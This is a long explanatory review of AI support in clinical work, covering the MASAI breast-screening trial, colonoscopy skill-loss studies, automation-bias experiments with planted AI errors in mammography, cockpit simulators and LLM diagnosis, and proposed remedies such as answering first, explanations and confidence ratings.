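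Several features of the trial may also have hidden a benefit. Fourteen days is too short to see most of the effects of treating high blood pressure. Officers in the two groups shared clinics and could discuss cases, and one officer in the earlier study noticed that colleagues without the tool were writing better notes too. Penda audits its clinics and gives staff regular feedback, so there may have been less room for improvement than at an ordinary clinic.

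Penda had chosen GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly, but by late 2026 the model was several generations old. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared Kenyan clinicians with five other models, including OpenAI's later o3, on 507 written cases. According to the study's preprint, the models gave more accurate and safer answers than the clinicians, and o3 scored highest on most measures.

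A newer model might find more of the errors in visits that GPT-4o marked green. It would help less with the red alerts, because the panel already considered most of their advice sound and officers fully followed only a fifth of it.

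## AI in cancer screening: second readers and loss of skill

Before Penda introduced its software, a clinical officer often had nobody to consult. In European breast screening programmes, by contrast, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Some programmes now use AI to decide which mammograms need a second radiologist.

### Why two radiologists read each mammogram

Fewer than 1 in 100 women screened for breast cancer have it, and a radiologist spends well under a minute on each digital mammogram. Even experienced radiologists miss some tumours.

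The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) combine studies of single and double reading. With a second reader, programmes found 497 cancers per 100,000 mammograms instead of 460, and had 22% fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due). Double reading also produced about 443 more false alarms per 100,000 mammograms, though this could be due to chance.

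The expert panel recommended double reading only conditionally. Most of the evidence came from X-ray film, which digital images have since replaced. Ten members considered the benefit small and nine considered it moderate.

Programmes also need a rule for when the two radiologists disagree. If a programme recalls every woman whose image either radiologist finds suspicious, it misses fewer cancers but calls back more healthy women for tests. This is the earlier two-reviewer model's rule that both must approve, where approving means judging the image normal. Programmes usually soften this rule by having the two readers discuss the image until they agree (consensus) or by having a third reader decide (arbitration).

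The two readings are not always independent. In Skåne, the region of southern Sweden that hosted the main AI trial, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment, so a tired second reader can simply agree with it.

### How the MASAI trial used AI

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and the reading then went as follows:

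1. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
2. The radiologists saw the score from the start. They read the images unmarked first and then turned on the program's marks around suspicious areas, which were available for scores of 8 to 10.
3. The program flagged roughly the top 1% as extra-high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
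4. As in ordinary screening, two radiologists met to discuss difficult cases. The program never made the final decision.

The researchers wanted to use the bias that AI introduces. They expected radiologists to search an examination harder if they knew it was high-risk, and to raise fewer false alarms if they knew it was low-risk. The table shows how unevenly the cancers were spread among the first 40,000 women in the AI group. It leaves out about 300 examinations that the program failed to score.

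| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

These figures suggest that a second reader adds little for low scores, but they can't prove it. They include only the cancers that radiologists found, and a lone radiologist who trusts a low score may find fewer. Cancers missed this way would appear later as interval cancers, so the researchers made those the trial's main outcome.

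### The final results

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported the cancers found and the workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (2025). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). The numbers of interval cancers are from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

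| Result | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found, which for the AI group is 338 ÷ (338 + 82). Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared. With AI, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings, found more cancers and raised hardly any more false alarms.

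MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The researchers chose a margin of 20% because they were willing to accept slightly more interval cancers in return for much less work. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported reading met the non-inferiority criterion because the upper end of that interval is just below 1.20, the limit set by the 20% margin.

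The ratio of 0.88 is also the source of the "12% fewer" headlines. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%. The AI group did have 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the result does not show that AI caused a reduction. If the two methods were equally good, chance would still produce a difference this large in about four trials out of ten. By the standard sample-size formula, confirming a true 12% reduction would take roughly 600,000 women in each group.

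The higher sensitivity is better established (p = 0.031), but it comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the most favourable end of the confidence interval as 0.70 fewer per 1,000 women, and even that amounts to only about 37 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably have stayed hidden until a later screening, and some might never have caused illness. A woman can benefit considerably from having a dangerous cancer found two years sooner, but treatment for a harmless one only hurts her.

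The types of extra cancer found are moderately reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue, and most of these were small. The other 23 were still confined to where they started, and none of these was of the lowest grade, which is the most likely to be harmless. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

The study also tested the scores, the marks and the second readings together, so its results don't show the separate effect of each. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and they worked at a single centre with one AI program.

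Other programmes give the AI a more independent role. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists did not see the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the image to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist found it suspicious (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that replacing one of the two radiologists with AI in that study increased the number of cancers found by 4%, compared with 29% in MASAI. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's gain may have been larger because its radiologists saw the AI's scores and marks, though the studies also used different software.

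### Experiments that mislead radiologists

In 2023, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reported how radiologists responded to wrong advice. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

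| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The gap between their results with good and bad suggestions overstates the harm, because nobody rated the images unaided and part of the gap comes from good suggestions improving the ratings. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion* that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than software in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

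In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British screening service with a real commercial AI program. The readers assessed 60 cases unaided, then again with the program six weeks later. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the program missed. The typical reader found 71% of these cancers unaided but only 39% with the program, and the extra misses were errors of omission.

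The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, the readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane uses the eye-tracking results to explain the lost sensitivity. But a 6% drop in this rate seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Readers may have looked at the tumours but judged them harmless because the AI hadn't marked them.

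The readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone. Their specificity rose from 21% to 39% on images of healthy women that the program wrongly marked. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm unaided and two did so with AI. The program's marks on that image carried low suspicion scores, which may have reassured the readers. Every reader worked unaided first, so the study cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of seeing the cases again.

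In an earlier eye-tracking study, by contrast, 12 radiologists read 150 cases, half of them with cancer, and were more accurate with AI, according to Technology Networks' *AI Support Improves Accuracy in Breast Cancer Screening*. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that they also spent more time looking at the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the AI flags the right place, but it leaves less attention for a tumour elsewhere.

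### Why a programme can improve when its readers are misled

The experiments are compatible with the MASAI trial because they measure what happens when the software is wrong, whereas MASAI measured the combined result for all cases, most of which the software got right.

Let a be the share of cancers that the software flags, g the increase in radiologists' chance of finding a flagged cancer, and l the decrease in their chance of finding an unflagged one. AI support then leads to more cancers being found overall when

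a·g > (1 − a)·l.

In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the software flagged 26 of 40 cancers (65%), and radiologists' detection rate for the cancers it missed fell by about 32 percentage points. To offset that loss, they would have had to find flagged cancers 17 percentage points more often. If the software had flagged 85% of cancers and the loss had stayed the same, a gain of 6 points would have been enough. The same tendency to overlook unflagged cancers can therefore outweigh the software's benefit in a test where it misses many cancers, but not in a screening programme where it misses few.

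People also miss more cancers as cancers become rarer, according to Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). MASAI counteracted this by collecting the high-risk examinations in a separate list. Because 1 in 14 of those examinations led to a cancer diagnosis, radiologists had good reason to look at them carefully.

MASAI's procedure may also have protected readers from automation bias. Radiologists first read the images without the program's marks, and they did not always follow the program, recalling only 38.9% of the women it had flagged as extra-high risk. Lång and colleagues took the unchanged number of false alarms as a sign that automation bias had done no harm. However, false alarms would rise if radiologists followed wrong warnings, but not if they missed cancers because a low score had made them less careful.

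An average improvement can also hide losses for some women. Radiologists in the AI group found more cancers of most types but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a study that found no sign of AI giving these cancers lower scores. But if an AI system does make radiologists more likely to miss certain cancers, women with those cancers will be worse off even if screening finds more cancers overall.

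The history of such software is a reason for caution. American clinics widely adopted an earlier generation of computer-aided detection, but Pesapane notes that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The clearest evidence that clinicians may lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

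AI generally raises the adenoma detection rate while it is switched on. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports a similar benefit in more than 334,000 examinations at American veterans' hospitals.

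Zhou's article mainly reviews a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, which compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced it in late 2021. After the introduction, the centres used AI in some examinations but not others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. The figure for examinations with AI comes from The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*.

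| Period | AI during the examination | Examinations with an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | No | 226 of 795 (28.4%) |
| After AI arrived | No | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |
| After AI arrived | Yes | 186 of 734 (25.3%) |

The fall of 6 percentage points in unaided detection has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Skill loss is a possible explanation, but the study was observational, so anything else that changed that winter could also have affected the result. For example, Zhou points out that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for growths. If the clinics became busier and doctors hurried, they would have found fewer growths.

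A change in patients or workload could also explain the last row of the table. Detection with AI was no higher than unaided detection had been before AI was introduced, although AI normally raises it. Either the doctors had lost enough skill to cancel out the benefit, or adenomas had become harder for everyone to find.

The share of men among the patients rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised detection slightly because doctors find adenomas more often in men. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. However, doctors found advanced adenomas about as often as before, and they found eight cancers after AI arrived compared with six before. If there was a real loss, it was mainly in detecting smaller growths.

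Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. The doctors may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the AI's marks. In another study that Zhou cites, doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the AI was running. Such a habit would harm patients just as much but might be easier to reverse.

Yuichi Mori, the Polish study's senior author, also suggested in The ASCO Post that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, the unaided doctors in those trials may already have lost some skill. Zhou considers this hard to support without knowing which doctors in those trials had used AI before.

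A longer study in Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline at one centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and the researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had detected many adenomas before the centre installed AI maintained a higher detection rate in the rooms without it, and those who had detected few showed no significant change.

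This study was also observational. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the patients examined without AI and 16 in those examined with it. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) attributes this mostly to unmeasured differences between the patients, since tumours that large are hard to overlook even without AI. Such differences could also have hidden a modest loss of skill. The two studies do not settle whether AI weakens experienced doctors' skills, but the Japanese results make it less likely that a large decline is inevitable.

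### Proposals to preserve skill

After the Polish study, experts called for regular practice without AI, training and performance monitoring, as The Decoder reported. Bainbridge had recommended much the same for plant operators in 1983. Practice without AI is sensible, but neither colonoscopy study shows how much is enough. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations unaided after AI arrived, so if they did lose skill, that amount of practice did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and showed no decline.

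Sánchez proposes regularly auditing clinicians' unaided performance and recording how often they disagree with the AI, but notes that researchers still have to test whether these measures work. Auditing individual doctors would be slow, because reliably detecting a fall from 28% to 22% would take about 800 unaided colonoscopies by the same doctor before the change and 800 after it. The 19 Polish doctors averaged 76 each over the whole study. Clinics could pool results across a team, or test doctors on recordings that contain known growths, though people may search more carefully when they know they are being tested.

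Pesapane advises radiologists to read each image before opening the AI's output, and to write a line whenever they disagree with it. Reading first is a form of cognitive forcing, and it keeps radiologists practising on every case. The MASAI trial included a partial version of this, since radiologists saw the AI's score first and its marks only later. Every radiologist in the AI group used the same order, so the trial does not show whether it helped.

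Other proposals aim to make people question the AI's advice. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggests showing how probable each output is, teaching users how the system reaches its results, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a related test in which six radiologists read 200 examinations unaided, then with AI ratings, and finally with ratings and heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI. The researchers had secretly changed 30% of the ratings by one category.

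AuntMinnieEurope reports that the least experienced readers' rate of automation bias fell from 41.7% to 20.0% with heatmaps. Across all six readers, about one in five of the altered ratings still led to a biased decision. The heatmaps always came last, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The study measured how well readers resisted wrong advice, which is different from keeping the ability to work without advice.

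Trainees who learn with AI may never acquire the unaided skill, though the little evidence available is favourable. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. An AI that points out growths may teach beginners what to look for, but the study covered only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could explain the result.

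## Experiments in which the computer's advice is wrong

People who run a screening programme can seldom know what a radiologist would have decided without the software, so experimenters deliberately put errors in its advice. Psychologists developed this method with flight simulators in the 1990s, and the mammography experiments with misleading ratings later used it.

### The simulated cockpit

In the founding experiment, published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students fly eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each on a desktop computer. The students had to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target using a joystick, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong,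 but said the gauges and the map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at another six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students using the aid followed about 65% of the wrong instructions (errors of commission) and missed 41% of the unannounced events (errors of omission). Students without the aid missed only 3% of the same events.

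The aid still improved the students' overall performance. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the scores from which this table is calculated:

| Type of event | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
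| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid led to about 11 more correct responses on events where it was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. Breast screening involves the same trade-off, since software can help overall while making radiologists worse at detecting the cancers it misses. The aid was wrong at 12% of events. If the students had kept responding at these rates, it would have reduced correct responses overall once it was wrong at more than about 20%.

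The students followed the aid even though they thought it was fallible. On average, they estimated that it gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who thought it was wrong more often made fewer errors, while those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, none of which supported the warning. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough evidence to shut down an engine.

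### Doctors who receive wrong diagnoses

Recent experiments use large language models, which give their advice in fluent prose. Sánchez considers it plausible that confident wording increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in how to use language models and evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

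Assessors scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The score covered the doctor's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors who received no planted errors averaged 84.9%, and those who received them averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

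These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the other three, the adjusted loss on those cases was about 28 points. The training did not prevent the loss. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether training reduced the loss.

### A heart-sound aid that gets worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) tested whether doctors are better at resisting wrong advice when they can see that a system is failing. In the study, 48 doctors classified heart sounds with an AI aid whose accuracy the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The doctors' own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58% (results summarised in Neely, 2026, *A human in the loop is not a control*).

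Only six of the 48 doctors (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the aid had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5% said it had. A hospital that relied on its doctors to report a failing system would therefore have heard from few of them.

However, the doctors were not simply copying the aid. If they had, they would have scored 90% at the start and zero at the end. They did worse than the aid while it was good and much better once it was useless, so they relied on it too little in the first stage and too much in the last. The last stage was also artificial, because the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual display, and this may have caused some of the fall in accuracy. Neely adds that 38% of the participants were still in training and that real systems rarely fail so abruptly.

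### Learning from patients who contradict the AI

For *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited doctors through an online survey platform and asked them to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug and then learned at once whether the patient had recovered, whereas those in the heart-sound study had to judge each case by ear.

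The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the doctors rated how effective the drug had been for each group, from 0 to 100.

| Experiment and label | Patients given the drug | Average rating of the drug | Correct rating |
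|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average doctor withheld an effective drug from about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients. If those patients had received it, six or seven more of them would have recovered. In the second, the drug did the imaginary patients no harm, but a real doctor who believed in it might have used it instead of a treatment that worked.

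The label "highly sensitive" encouraged the doctors to give most patients the drug, which made it harder for them to see that it had no effect. In the second experiment, the average doctor treated 23 or 24 of the patients with this label and saw about 16 of them recover, which looks like success. Patients recovered just as often without the drug, but the doctors could learn this only by comparing recovery rates between treated and untreated patients, and the average doctor had left only six or seven untreated.

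Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was much simpler than clinical work, where doctors know a patient's history and have more than two options. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, since a classification is usually based on many more patients than one doctor sees. Following the label at first was therefore reasonable, but on average the doctors still believed in it after 60 contradictory cases.

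### Is the computer to blame, or the wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that losses like those in the Pakistani trial show the effect of wrong information from any source. A doctor who receives a mistaken letter from a specialist may also reach the wrong diagnosis, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), lists only two groups, and both received advice from ChatGPT, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the advice's source from the effect of its errors.

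The 14-point difference is also between a group given wrong advice and a group given sound advice, so part of it may reflect the help that the second group received. To settle the matter, researchers would need at least two more groups, one with no advice and one with the same errors attributed to a human colleague. If, to use invented figures, doctors scored 80% without advice, 74% with a colleague's wrong advice and 72% with the same advice from a computer, the wrong information would have lowered scores by six points and the computer label by only two more.

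In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors interview simulated patients by voice in 260 consultations. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only some. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestions reached the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who did not see them.

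About 70% of the apparent copying would thus have happened without the AI, because difficult cases mislead both doctors and software. The remaining 17 points could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The errors were the AI's own, in cases chosen for their difficulty. The overlap would probably be smaller in an experiment with planted errors, because doctors would be less likely to make an error on their own if a researcher had invented it.

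Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, compared teachers' responses to the same wrong advice from a human and from an AI. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved 8, so the suggested mark was too harsh. The rest saw an exercise with one correct answer, which deserved 2, so the mark was too generous. The teachers then gave their own mark.

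When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers missed the fair mark by an average of 1.38 points if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjustment, the AI label added 0.30 points to the error, or 22% of the error with the human label. When the suggested mark was too generous, the label made no clear difference (1.93 points with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label).

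The objection is therefore largely right about this task. As Silicon Canals notes, teachers stayed close to the suggested mark no matter who was said to have given it, even though they could work out the fair mark by counting ticks. The AI label made their marks less accurate in only one direction, and by less than a third of a point out of ten. But every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the study does not show how far from the fair mark they would have been without one.

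Goulas and colleagues think that teachers took a harsh mark as a sign of a competent grader. However, the teachers rated the supposed grader only after marking the exercise, and those who had just left a mark unchanged had a reason to rate its grader highly. The AI label had a clear effect on younger teachers and on those confident with technology, but none on older or less confident teachers. The researchers caution that the differences between these groups are uncertain.

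Vinas and colleagues' results also support the objection. In an earlier study, they gave internet users a similar task without attributing the classification to an AI, and found the same pattern. Among the doctors in their first experiment, neither attitudes to AI nor confidence in this system predicted how they used the drug.

Errors of omission fit the objection less well. The students in the cockpit experiment missed 41% of the events that the computer did not announce, instead of 3%, although nobody had given them false information. They had stopped looking because the computer usually alerted them. A human lookout who usually called out the events might have had the same effect, but the experiment did not include one.

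A hospital deciding whether to buy a system needs to know whether its doctors will do better with it than without it, and the source of the error hardly matters for that decision. The source matters more when choosing a remedy. If people trusted computers too much, warnings might be enough. If they follow any plausible answer placed in front of them, it makes more sense to change when and how the answer appears.

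### Making people answer first

Buçinca and colleagues tested several cognitive forcing designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that they reduced over-reliance more than simply explaining the AI's recommendations did. People liked the designs less, and the designs mainly helped those who enjoy demanding thought. An institution that introduced cognitive forcing might therefore give the least help to the employees who need it most, and many of the others might resist it.

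In the heart-sound study, some doctors had to form their own view before seeing the aid's answer, which was expected to improve their performance but did not. In the last stage, when the aid was always wrong, they got 52% of the sounds right, compared with 65% for doctors who saw the aid's answer first. Some of that gap may be due to chance, because the study included only 48 doctors.

The design of the last stage suggests two reasons for the failure. Recording an answer first protects people only as far as that answer is good, and the mismatched sounds and displays may have made the doctors' first answers poor. Agreement with the aid was also misleading, because the aid was always wrong. Any doctor whose first answer matched it was wrong too, but would probably have taken the match as confirmation. Neither explanation has been tested, and the second applies only when a system is wrong very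 often, since agreement with a system that is usually right is a good sign.

Even when cognitive forcing works, it may lead people to resist good advice as well as bad, because they have already committed to an answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, cites research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. Asking people to answer first is therefore most useful where they are skilled without the system and the system's errors are fairly common.

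### Explanations

An explanation might let people check the reasoning behind advice instead of simply trusting it. Spitzer and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors.

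| Format of the advice | Model's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over working without AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The last column gives ranges because the results varied with whether the explanation accompanying the wrong diagnosis was correct.

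The list did the most harm when its first diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options can look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth, even though doctors routinely draw up such lists to keep an open mind.

They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those given a diagnosis with almost no explanation. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, which would have raised the radiologists' scores even if they had ignored the reasoning. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it disappeared when the researchers considered only cases in which the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

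### Confidence ratings, warnings and training

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy for the automation bias they had found the year before. They gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half the doctors also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been in tests, along with a percentage and a traffic-light colour showing each recommendation's likely accuracy. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

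The researchers call this a nudge, a small change in how a choice is presented, but the colours also contained new information. They were based on the average rating from three language models of different families, so the doctors were in effect getting a second opinion on ChatGPT's advice. The trial tested the reminder and the colours together, but the colours probably accounted for most of the effect, because a doctor cannot tell from a general accuracy figure which of six recommendations to doubt.

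The result may not fully apply to errors a model makes on its own. The researchers wrote the mistakes themselves, and the three other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. Models trained on similar texts may share some of ChatGPT's own errors, and this common-cause failure would put a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

Simple instructions to be careful have been less effective. In another experiment in her NASA report, Skitka gave 144 students the simulated flying task, either alone or in pairs, always with the monitoring aid. For some, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid. Neither this prompt nor a second crew member made a difference, although both students in a pair were responsible for watching the gauges and map. The second student also had to solve multiplication problems, which represented a copilot's other duties.

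Some training reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed, but none reduced the number of unannounced events that they missed, probably because these events came with no instruction to check. Students with ordinary training followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions on average, and those told that they must check every instruction followed 3.31. Students who learned specifically about errors of omission and commission, and how to prevent them, followed 2.59.

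### When the model is better than the doctor

All these remedies aim to make people more critical of advice, which helps only if the advice is worse than their own judgement. In a late 2023 trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American doctors to use either a language model and their usual reference sources or the reference sources alone (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). The typical score per case was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

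The doctors had access to better answers than their own but gained almost nothing from them. A remedy that made them even more sceptical would have prevented few errors and led them to reject more good advice.

Later trials have been more favourable to doctors who work with a model. Cusacovich and colleagues describe a second GPT-4 trial that found a modest improvement, and more recent trials in which the gains seemed to depend on training or on a procedure for working with the model. In their own study, the correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, and the doctors without AI could not look anything up, although they could in a real clinic. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the model alone still outperformed every group of radiologists.

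These comparisons favour the model in one respect, because a written case sets out in a few lines the facts that someone has already judged relevant. In a clinic, the doctor has to gather those facts, as the Kenyan clinical officers did before AI Consult could comment on their notes.

### What people learn while AI helps them

Better performance with a system can also hide a failure to learn. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The assistant did not make them clearly faster either. Programmers who asked it about concepts, or requested explanations along with the code, tended to learn more than those who let it write the code for them.

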